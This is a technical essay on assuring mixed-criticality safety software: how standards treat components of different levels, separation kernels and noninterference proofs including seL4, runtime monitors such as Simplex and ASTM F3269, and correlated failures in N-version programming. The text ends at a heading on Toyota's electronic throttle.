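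Under IEC 61508-3, software that performs safety functions of different levels takes the highest level unless the developers show adequate independence between the functions. ISO 26262 has the same rule for components that share a larger element, such as one control unit. Under IEC 62304, the software as a whole has a class, and each component inherits it unless the manufacturer documents why a different class is justified and how the component is segregated from the rest.

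The infusion pump's software would probably start in class C, because a wrong dose can kill. Its log would also be in class C until the manufacturer explained why it could not affect the dose. IEC 62304 gives separate processors that share no resources as an example of segregation. The condition about resources is important because software on a separate processor can still use up something the pump needs, as when Tandem's phone app drained the insulin pump's battery.

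NASA instead classifies software as either safety-critical or not. Tashakkor's *Verification and Validation of the OS for NASA* explains that software is safety-critical if, for example, it contributes to a hazardous condition or helps to control one. NASA's *Safety-Critical Software Design Requirements* has safety staff check that the design isolates safety-critical elements and data from the rest. Developers elsewhere can avoid this isolation by verifying everything to the highest level, but a NASA project with both kinds of software must isolate them even then.

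NASA's requirements for safety-critical software have no explicit rule that mixed software takes the highest level, but the definition of safety-critical software leads to much the same result. A component that can overwrite safety-critical data can contribute to a hazard, so it is itself safety-critical until something prevents the interference. The common reading of the five standards is therefore right about the default, although NASA's requirements only imply it.

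Safety standards differ in what developers must prove before verifying a component less strictly. DO-178C does not allow breaches of a partition, but IEC 61508-3 also accepts a design in which developers show that they control any violation of independence. For example, if a low-level component overruns its time, a timer might stop it before a high-level component misses a deadline.

ISO 26262 lets components of different levels coexist if developers show freedom from interference, which means that a failure in one component cannot spread to another and break a safety requirement. It also lets developers split a requirement between redundant components and give each a lower level, but only if they show independence, which also rules out failures with a common cause. Ariane 5's two guidance units did not disturb each other, but they would have failed the independence test because they ran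 identical software.

The standards base their levels on different things, too. In DO-178C the level depends on the severity of the failure. An ASIL also depends on how often drivers are in the dangerous situation and whether they could avoid the harm, while a SIL reflects how much the safety function must reduce the risk. A 2015 amendment to IEC 62304 lets manufacturers take account of protection outside the software, such as a hardware limit on the pump's motor.

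NASA treats the components it calls safety-critical more uniformly. According to Tashakkor, tests of all of them must achieve full MC/DC, which DO-178C requires only for level A. Each must also have a cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through its code, of 15 or less. A technical authority can waive either requirement for a stated reason, and a project manager can also waive the complexity limit. Requirements for the remaining software depend on its use, its importance to the mission and how much people rely on it. Tashakkor's slides list 101 requirements for the two highest classes of software and 12 for class E.

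NASA also leaves less of the classification to the developers. Under its *Software Safety-Critical Requirements*, the engineering and safety authorities decide together whether software is safety-critical. If they disagree, each takes the matter up its own chain of command.

| Standard and edition | Levels, from least to most strict | Term for separation | Evidence for a lower level | Main difference |
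|---|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C (2011) | E to A | Partitioning | Confirmation that the partitioning holds, required from level D upwards | Does not tolerate breaches |
| IEC 61508-3 (second edition, 2010) | SIL 1 to SIL 4 | Independence | A documented case covering both memory and timing | Accepts violations that the design controls |
| ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) | QM, then ASIL A to ASIL D | Freedom from interference | Analysis of memory, timing and exchanged data, and evidence from testing that partitions work | Allows lower levels for redundant components if they are independent |
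| IEC 62304 (2006, amended 2015) | Class A to class C | Segregation | A written rationale and, for class C, an account of how to keep the segregation effective | Leaves the method of proof largely to the manufacturer |
| NASA-STD-8739.8B (2022) | Not safety-critical, safety-critical | Partitioning or isolation | Analysis of the design by safety staff | Requires isolation even if it saves no verification |

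Committees have been revising the three international standards, so a project that starts in late 2026 should check whether a new edition has replaced the one listed here.

### Whether the proof of separation is only paperwork

A team under pressure to save money has a reason to declare its components independent. It could describe the memory protection, fill in a checklist and file both as evidence without checking that the protection works. AECL's safety analysis of the Therac-25 was equally poor evidence of safety because it left out programming errors.

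The wording of the standards does not rule out verifying a component less strictly. Holloway and Graydon looked for reasons why meeting a given set of DO-178C's objectives should be enough. They often found none in the standard or its supporting document, and could only assert that the objectives were sufficient. Developers may also propose their own activities for meeting an objective, if the regulator approves. IEC 62304 leaves still more to the manufacturer's written rationale.

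Defenders of these standards reply that assessors can insist on tests that try to break the partition. In the cockpit example, testers could replace the maintenance log with a version that tries to write to the attitude display's memory, never yields the processor and fills every queue it can reach. If the display then draws late or shows a wrong value, the log cannot stay at level D, however good the documents are.

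DO-178C lists partitioning violations among the errors that tests on the target computer typically reveal. ISO 26262 requires evidence from integration and testing that partitions are effective. It also highly recommends fault injection, the deliberate introduction of errors, for its two strictest levels.

How hard anyone tries to break the partition still depends on the assessor. The FAA tells its engineers to judge the protection between levels, but gives checklists and analysis as examples of how a developer might review it. An engineer who accepted a completed checklist without further questions would miss the point of the guidance, but might not clearly violate it.

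Hostile tests also cover only the channels that testers think to attack. Testers who filled every queue between Tandem's app and its pump might never have considered the battery. Assessors therefore need the paperwork as well, especially a list of everything the components share. Testers can use the list to choose attacks, and a reviewer who knows the hardware can check it for omissions.

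## How is the part that keeps components apart itself verified?

A light review of the pump's logging software is safe only if the partitioning software confines it correctly, and tests that try to break the partitioning cannot establish that alone. Since about 1980, researchers have therefore tried to make partitioning software small enough to prove correct, and to work out what a proof should establish.

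### Why a single policy needs exceptions

Some early military kernels let information flow from less secret places to more secret ones, but never back, and applied this rule to every program. *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) argued that nobody could properly verify a system built this way, because ordinary services such as the print spooler need exemptions from the rule. The system's security then depends on every exempted program as well as the kernel, and the models of the time did not define what had to be proved about those programs.

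His worst example is the ACCAT Guard, which passed messages between a highly classified system and a less classified one. Messages could go up freely, but a human officer had to approve each one that went down. Its designers built the Guard on a kernel that allowed only upward flow, so every downward message needed a program exempt from that rule. Verifying those programs took far more resources than the project had planned.

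Rushby proposed that designers first imagine each function on its own computer in its own box, with a few wires between the boxes. He applied this to a device that encrypts a computer's network traffic. One box handles the computer's side and another the network's side. An encryption unit between them encrypts the message bodies. The packet headers take a second route, because they must stay readable for the network to deliver the packets. A small program on that route, the censor, checks that what passes looks like a header. The software on the computer's side is too large to verify, but it can reach the network only through the encryption unit or the censor, so the censor is the only software that engineers have to verify for secrecy.

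A separation kernel runs all the boxes on one processor, but the software in each box cannot tell that it isn't running on a separate one. The kernel contains no rules about secrecy, so the censor needs no exemption from them. Engineers can verify the kernel and the censor separately, and a later change to the censor's rules does not invalidate the kernel's proof.

Britain's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment had already built such a kernel, the Secure User Environment, which took up about 5,000 words of memory. Its designers kept it small by giving each program a fixed area of memory and a fixed set of devices, and by banning direct memory access, which lets a device read and write memory without going through the processor's protection. They also left out scheduling, so each program ran until it gave up the processor. Rushby considered a program that never gave it up a reliability problem,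 not a security one. That risk is unacceptable in an infusion pump, which therefore needs partitioning in time as well as in space.

### Partitioning in space and time

In his 1999 report on avionics, Rushby defines two kinds of partitioning. Spatial partitioning prevents software in one partition from changing another's code or private data, or commanding its private devices. Temporal partitioning prevents software in one partition from affecting the service that another gets from a shared resource, including how soon the service comes, how long it lasts and how regular it is.

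The processor's memory management unit usually enforces spatial separation. While an ordinary program runs, this hardware checks or translates every memory address the program uses, according to tables that only the kernel can change. To switch programs, the kernel saves the contents of the processor's registers, then loads the next program's values and tables. If the kernel failed to restore the setting that controls how the processor rounds numbers, one program could alter another's arithmetic without touching its memory.

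Software can also check memory accesses. A tool examines a program's machine code and adds a check before each access that it cannot prove safe in advance. Rushby cites a reported overhead of 4 per cent for this method, but engineers have to analyse every program this way, whereas they verify a kernel and its hardware once.

The simplest way to partition time is a fixed schedule. Suppose the pump's processor repeats this one every 100 milliseconds (ms):

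| Time slot | Component |
|---|---|
| 0–20 ms | Dose control |
| 20–50 ms | Display |
| 50–70 ms | Dose control |
| 70–85 ms | Log |
| 85–95 ms | Updater |
| 95–100 ms | None |

Dose control must produce a motor pulse every 50 ms and needs at most 12 ms to calculate it. The display used to take 25 ms to draw the rate and finished at 45 ms. Larger digits take 45 ms to draw, so the display is still drawing at 50 ms, when a hardware timer interrupts it and the kernel starts dose control. The display continues in its next slot and finishes at 135 ms. The nurse sees the new digits 90 ms later than before, but the timing of the motor pulse does not change.

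The schedule wastes processor time. If the log finishes after 5 ms, the processor stays idle for the other 10 ms, because giving that time to another component would make that component's speed depend on the log. Engineers must also know how long the kernel can take. If the display makes a request just before its slot ends, and the kernel works on it for 3 ms before it can be interrupted, dose control starts 3 ms late. It still has 17 ms for its 12 ms of work, but a 10 ms delay would leave it only 10 ms, so it would overrun.

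### A definition of "no influence"

Rushby's 1981 paper also suggested a way to show that a kernel provides only the intended channels. A software channel is an object that one program writes and another reads. Engineers would cut each intended channel by replacing its object with two copies, one for each program. If the programs were then completely isolated, no other channel could have existed. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, reports that others later found a subtle flaw in this argument, but that his method for proving complete isolation survived with minor corrections.

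*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) gave a more lasting definition. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second can see. For any sequence of actions, the second group must see the same outputs if the first group's actions are deleted and the remaining actions are run from the same starting state. The definition covers every route through the system, including routes the designers never thought of, because it mentions only actions and outputs.

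In Rushby's notation, slightly simplified, `run(α)` is the state after the sequence of actions α, and `purge(α, u)` is what remains of α after deleting the actions of every component that may not influence u. The system is secure if, for every α and every action a by any component u,

`output(run(α), a) = output(run(purge(α, u)), a)`

Nobody can check this directly, because the number of sequences is unlimited. In a version of a theorem by Goguen and Meseguer, Rushby gives three conditions on single steps that together guarantee it. The conditions use a relation between states in which two states look alike to u if the part of the system that u can observe is the same in both.

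- Output consistency: if two states look alike to the component that takes an action, the action returns the same output in both.
- Step consistency: if two states look alike to u, they still look alike to u after the same action in both.
- Local respect: if a component may not influence u, then none of its actions changes what u observes.

The proof compares the full run with the purged one. They look alike to u at the start. If the next action survives the purge, both runs take it, and step consistency keeps them alike to u. If the purge deletes the action, only the full run takes it, and local respect means u cannot observe the change. The runs therefore look alike to u at any length, and output consistency ensures that u sees the same outputs.

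### Seven checks on a toy pump

A toy example, a pump with two partitions, shows how much work this saves. Dose control holds a rate, r, and the log holds a number of records, n, both starting at zero. Dose control has one action, `up`, which returns r, raises it by 1 and adds a record to the log. The log has one action, `clear`, which returns n and resets it to zero. Dose control may influence the log, but not the reverse. Dose control observes only r, and the log observes only n.

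Output consistency takes two checks: `up` returns r, which dose control observes, and `clear` returns n, which the log observes. Step consistency takes four, one for each pair of action and observer. For instance, if two states have the same r, they also have the same r after `up`. Local respect takes one, because `clear` is the only action by a component that may not influence the other, and it does not change r. These seven checks are enough to prove separation for sequences of any length, even though there are more than a million sequences of just 20 actions.

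Suppose a programmer limits the log to ten records and makes `up` do nothing when the log is full, so that the pump never changes a rate without recording it. A state with r = 3 and n = 9 looks the same to dose control as one with r = 3 and n = 10, but `up` raises the rate to 4 in the first and leaves it at 3 in the second. Step consistency therefore fails, and the failure can be traced to `up`.

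The full definition fails too. After ten `up` actions, a `clear` and another `up`, the rate is 11. Without the `clear`, the last `up` does nothing and the rate stays at 10. The log now influences the dose, although nobody changed the log. The programmer could remove this influence by having `up` overwrite the oldest record when the log is full, but then the hospital might be unable to reconstruct the treatment.

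Many real systems need a more complicated definition. Suppose the display may influence dose control only through a checking program. If the purge deletes the display's actions, it also removes the rates that the checker legitimately passed on, so any working pump would fail the test. Haigh and Young solved most of this problem in the 1980s by keeping a display action in the sequence if an action by the checker follows it. Rushby proved single-step conditions for this case as well.

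According to *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* (2016), van der Meyden later found a system that met this definition but was intuitively insecure, and proposed a stricter one. Rushby's single-step conditions also guarantee the stricter definition, so proofs that used them remained useful.

### The proof of seL4

seL4 is the best-known attempt to prove a whole kernel correct. It is a microkernel, which means that it runs only basic functions, such as memory protection and message passing, with full hardware privilege. Device drivers and file systems run as ordinary programs. A program can use something only if it holds a capability, a token that names the object and the permitted operations and that the program cannot forge. In a pump built on seL4, a display without a capability for the motor could not drive it.

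The team first wrote an abstract specification of everything the kernel should do. They then proved that the kernel's C code behaves only as the specification allows, using a design written in the language Haskell as an intermediate stage. People wrote the proofs, and a program called Isabelle/HOL checked each step. According to the research group Trustworthy Systems, the original version of the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of code.

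Designing, writing, documenting and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years, or one person-year for every 300 verified lines. The total includes work on research and tools that a second project could reuse.

Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe several later results for the kernel on certain Arm processors:

- The machine code does what the C code says, so users need not trust the compiler.
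- Programs cannot change data or gain access beyond what their capabilities allow.
- If engineers configure seL4 as a separation kernel, it satisfies a form of noninterference.
- Every request to the kernel finishes within a calculated maximum time. A separate analysis tool produced this result.

By then the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines. They still depended on the assembly code, the start-up code, the management of caches (small, fast copies of memory) and the hardware being correct, and the proof of noninterference needed further assumptions about the hardware. The proofs therefore show that the C code meets its specification on hardware that works as the model describes. This is still far stronger evidence than DO-178C requires at level A, where tests exercise the code thoroughly but cannot cover every state.

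By 2025 the project had extended the correctness proof to 64-bit processors from the x86, Arm and RISC-V families. Coverage differed, and on x86 the proof stopped at the C code. The general multicore version, in which several processor cores run the kernel, still lacked a full proof. An engineer who relies on "the verified kernel" therefore has to check which processor and settings the proof covers.

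### What a change to the kernel costs

The seL4 team published figures for re-proving the kernel after three changes made during the original project.

| Change | Size of the change | Cost of re-proving |
|---|---|---|
| A new request that combines several existing ones | One day to design and write | Less than one person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 12 per cent of the Haskell design changed, another 37 per cent added | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
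| Reply capabilities | Less than 5 per cent of the code | About one person-year |

A reply capability lets a program answer a message once. The kernel creates it when the message arrives and deletes it after use. Before the team added reply capabilities, the kernel created and deleted capabilities only under carefully controlled conditions, which many proofs relied on. Some of those conditions no longer held, so the team had to change them and re-prove the new versions for the entire kernel. This small change took 17 per cent as much effort as the original proof.

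The number of changed lines is therefore a poor predictor of the effort needed to reverify the kernel. As in the method of Owicki and Gries, that effort depends on how many assertions elsewhere the change affects. Klein and colleagues note that making the kernel small left its parts highly dependent on one another. Uniform review therefore suits the inside of a separation kernel, even in a system that relies on the kernel to justify reviewing its other components separately. A computer can recheck the whole proof after each change, and people need to repair only the parts that fail. AI-assisted proof, which came after these figures, may reduce the effort of those repairs.

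Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's designers, claims in *Microkernels Really Do Improve Security* (Cog Systems, 2018), a reprint of his blog post, that verification effort grows with the square of a program's size. At 26 million lines, Linux was about 2,600 times as long as seL4, so by this rule it would take almost seven million times as much effort to verify. Nobody has tested the rule on a program nearly that large. But even if effort grew only in proportion to code size, a proof of Linux would be impractical, because at one person-year per 300 lines it would take more than 80,000 person-years.

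### Would a small kernel have stopped real attacks on Linux?

In Linux, drivers, file systems and network software all run inside the kernel with full privilege, so a serious fault in any of them can expose the whole machine. In *The Jury Is In*, Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018) estimated how much it would help to run all of Linux's functions as separate programs on a microkernel. They took all 115 Linux vulnerabilities that a public catalogue rated critical as of late 2017 and assessed what each would have done in this hypothetical system.

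The researchers judged harm by considering a bug-free application that needed the network, file storage and the screen. They counted a vulnerability as removed if an attacker could no longer read or alter the application's data, or stop it from running. Two researchers classified each vulnerability independently, and the third decided when they disagreed. They excluded three entries that had too little information, which left 112.

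| Effect of the microkernel design | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 33 | 29% |
| Removed only if the kernel is also verified | 12 | 11% |
| Attacker can only stop one service | 19 | 17% |
| Attacker can still read or alter some data | 43 | 38% |
| No improvement | 5 | 4% |

One of the 33 was a fault in a driver for wireless accessories. A malicious network packet could make the driver copy too much data into memory, which in Linux could give the attacker control of the kernel. On a microkernel, the attacker would control only the driver, which the imaginary application does not use. One of the 12 was a mistake in managing memory pages. Even a microkernel has to manage these itself, so moving code out of the kernel does not remove the mistake, but verification does.

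Biggs and colleagues conclude that 96 per cent of the vulnerabilities would no longer have been critical. This is a best case for a system that nobody had built. They assumed that its designers would give every program only the access it needed and that the application would protect itself, for example by encrypting its network traffic. They did not estimate how many new faults the redesign would introduce. All three researchers worked at the institutions that developed seL4, and the statistical uncertainty they report, about nine percentage points, does not include any bias in their judgements.

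Some of those judgements were difficult. The text scores a file-system fault as a threat only to availability, because the application could encrypt its files, but the results table also lists the fault as a threat to confidentiality and integrity. Reclassifying this entry would barely change the totals, but the discrepancy shows how much a score depends on what the classifier expects the application to do.

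The study supports the claim that splitting the system into separate programs would have confined most of these faults, but it is weaker evidence for the exact share that would have been eliminated. Verification made a smaller contribution, 12 of 112, as expected from a list of Linux faults, most of which were in code that a microkernel does not contain.

### Small layers beneath large systems

Replacing Linux would be expensive, so some companies have put a smaller layer underneath it. Since Android 13, released in 2022, Google has offered a hypervisor called pKVM. A hypervisor runs several operating systems on one machine. On phones that support it, pKVM has more privilege than Android's Linux kernel and stops Linux from reading the memory of protected virtual machines. In August 2025 Google announced that pKVM had passed an independent evaluation at level 5, the highest in the SESIP certification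 scheme. The evaluation included demanding penetration tests.

Linux still decides when the protected machines run, so a faulty Linux kernel can stop them even if it cannot read their memory. This is acceptable for a phone that protects a secret key, but the same isolation layer would not justify a light review of Linux in a pump that must keep delivering a drug.

Amazon announced a similar layer for its cloud servers in December 2025. The Nitro Isolation Engine is a small component, separate from the rest of Amazon's hypervisor, that enforces isolation between customers' virtual machines. Amazon says it proved this isolation through formal verification. Large companies now seem to find it practical to verify a small privileged component under software that they cannot verify completely, though both accounts come from the companies that sell the products.

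### What the proofs leave out

Noninterference describes the order of actions and their outputs, but its usual model does not include timing, so two components can satisfy it and still delay each other through shared hardware. The problem is worst on multicore processors, where components run at the same time and compete for caches and access to memory.

Suppose the pump's display is moved to a second core. Dose control's calculation takes 12 ms, including 6 ms waiting for memory. The new display redraws constantly and keeps the path to memory so busy that each of dose control's memory accesses takes three times as long. The calculation now takes 6 + 18 = 24 ms and overruns its 20 ms slot. The display has written only to its own memory and used only its own core, so a kernel that checks only those two things would not detect the problem.

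Engineers can reserve parts of the cache for each component, limit how often a core may use memory, or keep the other cores idle while dose control runs. Each remedy sacrifices some of the speed they chose a multicore processor for. Under European and US guidance on multicore processors in aircraft (both numbered 20-193), developers should identify these interference channels and show that they have dealt with them. Testing dose control on an otherwise idle processor cannot show this.

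Timing can also leak secrets. By timing its own memory accesses, a program can work out which parts of the cache another program has used. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks, published in January 2018, used such measurements to read memory that the processor was supposed to protect. Meltdown let ordinary programs on many Intel processors read the kernel's memory, even when the kernel's code was correct. seL4's proof of noninterference does not cover timing channels.

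Hardware can also fail at random, as when a particle from space flips a bit in memory or in the processor. In his avionics report, Rushby calculates how much this adds to the risk when partitioning relies on software checks inside each program. If p is the chance that a flipped bit hits a given component, and x is the chance that such a hit makes that component breach another's partition, sharing the processor raises each component's risk from p to p(1 + x). If x is 1 in 100, the risk rises by 1 per cent. He worries more about a flipped bit in the memory management unit, which could send all of one component's memory accesses into another's area. He suggests using a fault-tolerant unit, or one that checks addresses without translating them.

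Wrong configuration is a more ordinary danger. A separation kernel enforces whatever permissions it receives, even wrong ones. If an integrator gives the display a capability for the motor, a perfectly verified kernel will let the display drive the motor. One of the five vulnerabilities that Biggs and colleagues could not mitigate was in a phone's touchscreen driver. The driver needed access to a shared set of wires inside the phone, and an attacker could use those wires to replace the unsigned software that starts the phone, gaining control before the kernel began to run. The table of permissions may be a few lines long, but any change to it needs the same strict review as a change to the kernel.

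### Bernstein's objection

The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein wrote the mail server qmail in the 1990s and divided it into several programs that ran under separate accounts, most with few privileges. In *Some Thoughts on Security After Ten Years of qmail 1.0* (2007), he concluded that minimising privilege had been a distraction. An attacker who takes over an unprivileged program that handles mail may not be able to control the rest of the computer, but can still read and alter the mail, which is what the users care about.

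The Linux study gives his objection some support. In 43 of the 112 cases, the attacker no longer controlled the whole system but could still read or alter some of the data the application relied on. Biggs and colleagues count these as improvements because the rest of the system survives, but they may help very little if a user's only valuable data is in the affected service.

Bernstein accepts separation that reduces the amount of code able to violate the user's requirements, which is also Lampson's reason for keeping the trusted computing base small. For example, a program that turns a compressed image into pixels can run in a partition where it can only read that image and write those pixels, so a malicious image can spoil only its own picture. Most of a mail server could still violate the user's requirements inside a partition, because it handles messages from many people and could mix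 them up or leak them.

A separation kernel can stop an infusion pump's display from overwriting the dose-control software's memory or taking its processor time, but the display still has to send that software the number the nurse typed. If the nurse types 5 and the display sends 50, and both are below the pump's maximum rate, the kernel will deliver the message correctly and the patient will receive ten times the intended dose.

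## Does a runtime monitor excuse the component it watches from strict review?

Engineers often add a runtime monitor to catch wrong commands that partitioning lets through. The monitor watches another component while that component runs, and can stop it, replace it or report its actions. This can justify a lighter review of the watched component, but only for hazards that the monitor detects in time, and only if the failures it should catch don't also disable it.

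### A simple component guarding a complex one

The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed the best-known design of this kind, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with two sorting programs. One is slow but simple enough to prove correct, and the other is fast but too complicated to verify. The system combines them as follows:

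1. The fast program receives the list and a time limit. It can move items only through a small verified program, which doesn't let it add, delete or alter any of them.
2. When the fast program finishes, the verified program goes through the list once to check that it is in order.
3. If the list is in order and on time, the system uses it. Otherwise the slow program sorts the items.

The restriction in the first step prevents the fast program from passing the check by replacing every item with a 7. With this restriction, the result is correct whatever the fast program does, so a programmer can replace that program without any new proof. This makes sorting an ideal case for separate review.

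A flight controller is harder to guard because there is often no quick way to check that a steering command is correct. Simplex checks only whether the aircraft would still be stable enough after the command for a simple, verified controller to take over. It rejects any command that might take the aircraft outside that margin and carries out the rest, even poor ones. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main controller and a simpler second one that uses control laws from the older 747.

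Simplex still requires verifying that faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the simple one or the software that switches between them, and that the simple component always runs on time. Adding a monitor therefore doesn't remove the need for partitioning in space and time. Sha also requires proof that the simple component works despite every fault the designers have assumed.

Aviation engineers call this approach run-time assurance. The standards body ASTM International first published a standard for it, F3269, in 2017. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), offers run-time assurance as an alternative to conventional assurance for functions that developers have found difficult to certify, such as an autopilot that uses machine learning. An input manager checks the incoming data. The complex function then produces an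 output, and a safety monitor compares that output, the aircraft's behaviour or both with fixed or calculated limits. A switch then passes on the output of either the complex function or a fallback, called the recovery function.

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues describe in *ASTM F3269* how the group revising the standard defined coverage. A monitor must be able to detect the complex function's misbehaviour, and a fallback must be able to keep the aircraft safe, at every speed, altitude or other condition in which the function will operate. If either is missing for some condition, the designers have to add it or forbid the aircraft to operate in that condition.

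### Switching while the fallback can still recover

A marked-up copy of the revision, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), distinguishes the predefined bounds, which the aircraft must never cross, from the trigger threshold at which the monitor switches. If the aircraft crosses the bounds, the whole run-time assurance system has failed. The monitor therefore switches earlier, at a threshold that the designers derive from those bounds.

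Suppose a drone flies at 20 metres per second towards a boundary it must not cross. Reading the sensors takes 0.1 seconds, the monitor's decision another 0.1, and starting the fallback 0.3. The drone covers 10 metres in that half second. The fallback then slows it by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs another 40 metres to stop. So the monitor must act at least 50 metres from the boundary, plus a safety margin. If the monitor acts at 30 metres, the drone still crosses the boundary at about 14 metres per second, even though the monitor detected the danger and the fallback worked as designed.

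Now a programmer updates the complex function so that the drone flies at 30 metres per second. The drone travels 15 metres during the delays and needs another 90 to stop, so the monitor must act at 105 metres. If the threshold is still 50 metres, the update makes the monitor act too late, even though the monitor's code hasn't changed. The designers could avoid this by having the monitor calculate its threshold from the current speed, which the standard allows. They could also have the monitor enforce a speed limit of 20 metres per second.

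Some harm is done before a fallback can act. Stopping an infusion pump, for example, does not remove an overdose the patient has already received. The monitor has to block the command before the pump delivers the drug, or limit the total dose so that even a wrong command would not be dangerous.

### The level of the monitor and the level of what it watches

DO-178C assigns a monitor the software level that matches the worst failure the watched function could cause. The watched function can then drop to the level that matches the effect of losing it, because the monitor should turn a wrong output into no output. Developers must show that the monitor detects the faults it is meant to detect under all necessary conditions. They must also show independence, which here means that a failure of the function doesn't also disable its protection.

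A wrong command from an autopilot might crash the aircraft, which would put the autopilot at level A. If the pilots can easily fly without it, losing it might only add to their work, which corresponds to level C. A level A monitor that disconnects the autopilot in time could then justify level C for the autopilot. A monitor that can only stop an infusion pump doesn't justify a less strict review of the pump if losing the drug is as dangerous as a wrong dose.

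F3269 goes further, because the complex function may have no conventional assurance evidence. But Nagarajan and colleagues explain that if the function's task would normally require level A, the components that bound its behavior need level A. Developers save effort only if these components are much simpler than the function they guard. The larger saving may come later, because ASTM wants designers to be able to upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval.

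IEC 61508 has a similar rule for industrial plants. A plant's ordinary control system does not need a safety integrity level if a separate, independent protection system deals with the hazard. The owners then may not claim that the control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (10⁻⁵ per hour). Claiming a lower rate would mean relying on the control system for safety, so its software would need a safety integrity level.

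Airbus did not use monitoring to reduce the verification of the A320's flight controls. Each flight-control computer has a control channel and a monitoring channel, which run different software. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023), in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, report that Airbus developed all of this software to the strictest level of the time and treated the differences between channels as an extra precaution. A manufacturer can therefore add a monitor and still review its software almost uniformly.

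### Why independence can matter more than detection

Suppose a component fails dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, or once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor catches 99 per cent of these failures. The monitor misses the other 1 per cent, so the residual rate of harm is 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ per hour.

This assumes that no failure affects both components. Suppose instead that 5 per cent of the dangerous failures also disable the monitor, perhaps because they corrupt memory that both use. All of those failures cause harm, along with 1 per cent of the remaining 95 per cent:

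`10⁻⁴ × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 5.95 × 10⁻⁶ per hour`

The residual rate is now about six times higher. A thousand pumps running all year would have about 52 harmful failures instead of 9. The next table shows the same calculation for a better monitor and for different shares of common failures.

| Failures that also disable the monitor | Residual rate if it catches 99% of the rest | Residual rate if it catches 99.9% of the rest |
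|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 5% | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

If a component shares 5 per cent of its failures with its monitor, and the monitor misses 1 per cent of the others, cutting those misses tenfold lowers the rate of undetected failures by only about 14 per cent. Cutting the shared failures to 1 per cent lowers it by two thirds. Independence therefore matters more than the detection rate here, although the reverse would be true of a monitor that missed a fifth of all failures.

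The residual rate is also proportional to the failure rate of the watched component. If lighter review lets that component fail ten times as often, harm becomes ten times as frequent, even with the same monitor. Developers who rely on a monitor therefore still need some evidence about the component it watches.

Real detection rates may be far below 99 per cent. Ashmore and colleagues describe a 1985 experiment on an 8,000-line naval command system. Its software checked the result of a block of code and, if the result was unacceptable, restored the earlier state and tried an alternative. This handled 165 of 222 potential failures, or 74 per cent. The experimenters thought their prototype for saving and restoring the state had limited the result. With a monitor that caught 74 per cent of failures, and no common failures, the component in the calculation would still cause harm at 2.6 × 10⁻⁵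 per hour.

### Do independently written programs fail independently?

The 5 per cent in the calculation is invented, and developers rarely have a measured figure to replace it. The best-known evidence on failures that programs share comes from N-version programming, in which several teams each write their own version of a program from the same specification and the system takes a majority vote of the results. If the versions fail independently, two will rarely be wrong at once.

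In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each separately wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million simulated inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

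Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Independent failures would have produced about 127 inputs with two or more failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post that repeats the calculation. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level.

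About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson blamed a poor understanding of geometry rather than the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist who had helped invent N-version programming, objected to the experiment, as did several of his former students. They argued that it used a casual classroom process and too little testing, and that a rigorous method would have eliminated most of the faults. Their later experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles had found few identical faults.

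Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA group had not tested for statistical independence. Counting identical faults is not enough, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics had meanwhile tested 20 programs from a more controlled process and also rejected independence. This is good evidence against the claim that poor methods alone explained Knight and Leveson's result, though all these experiments used small programs written by students.

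Using several versions can help, and Knight and Leveson never claimed otherwise. In their data, the average program failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs, while a vote among three failed on about 0.004 per cent, roughly 17 times less often. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the vote would have failed on only about 0.0001 per cent, so a safety case that assumed independence would have understated the vote's failure rate almost fortyfold.

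Programs written by AI have the same problem. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave coding agents from five vendors the specification the students had used. The agents wrote 23 programs in each of three languages. Shape of Code reports that at least two programs failed together 426 times in Pascal (independence predicts 6), 424 times in Python (57) and 424 times in Rust (6). Using different agents or languages to write a component and its monitor is therefore weak evidence that the two will fail independently.

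A Simplex monitor has an advantage over a second version of the same program because its task is simpler. A monitor that only compares a dose with a maximum needs none of the code that calculates the dose, so a mistake in that calculation is unlikely to recur in the monitor. Sha argues in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* that reliability depends less on how different the components are than on having a simple, reliable core. But if the specification gives the wrong maximum, both components will use it.

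### Toyota's electronic throttle

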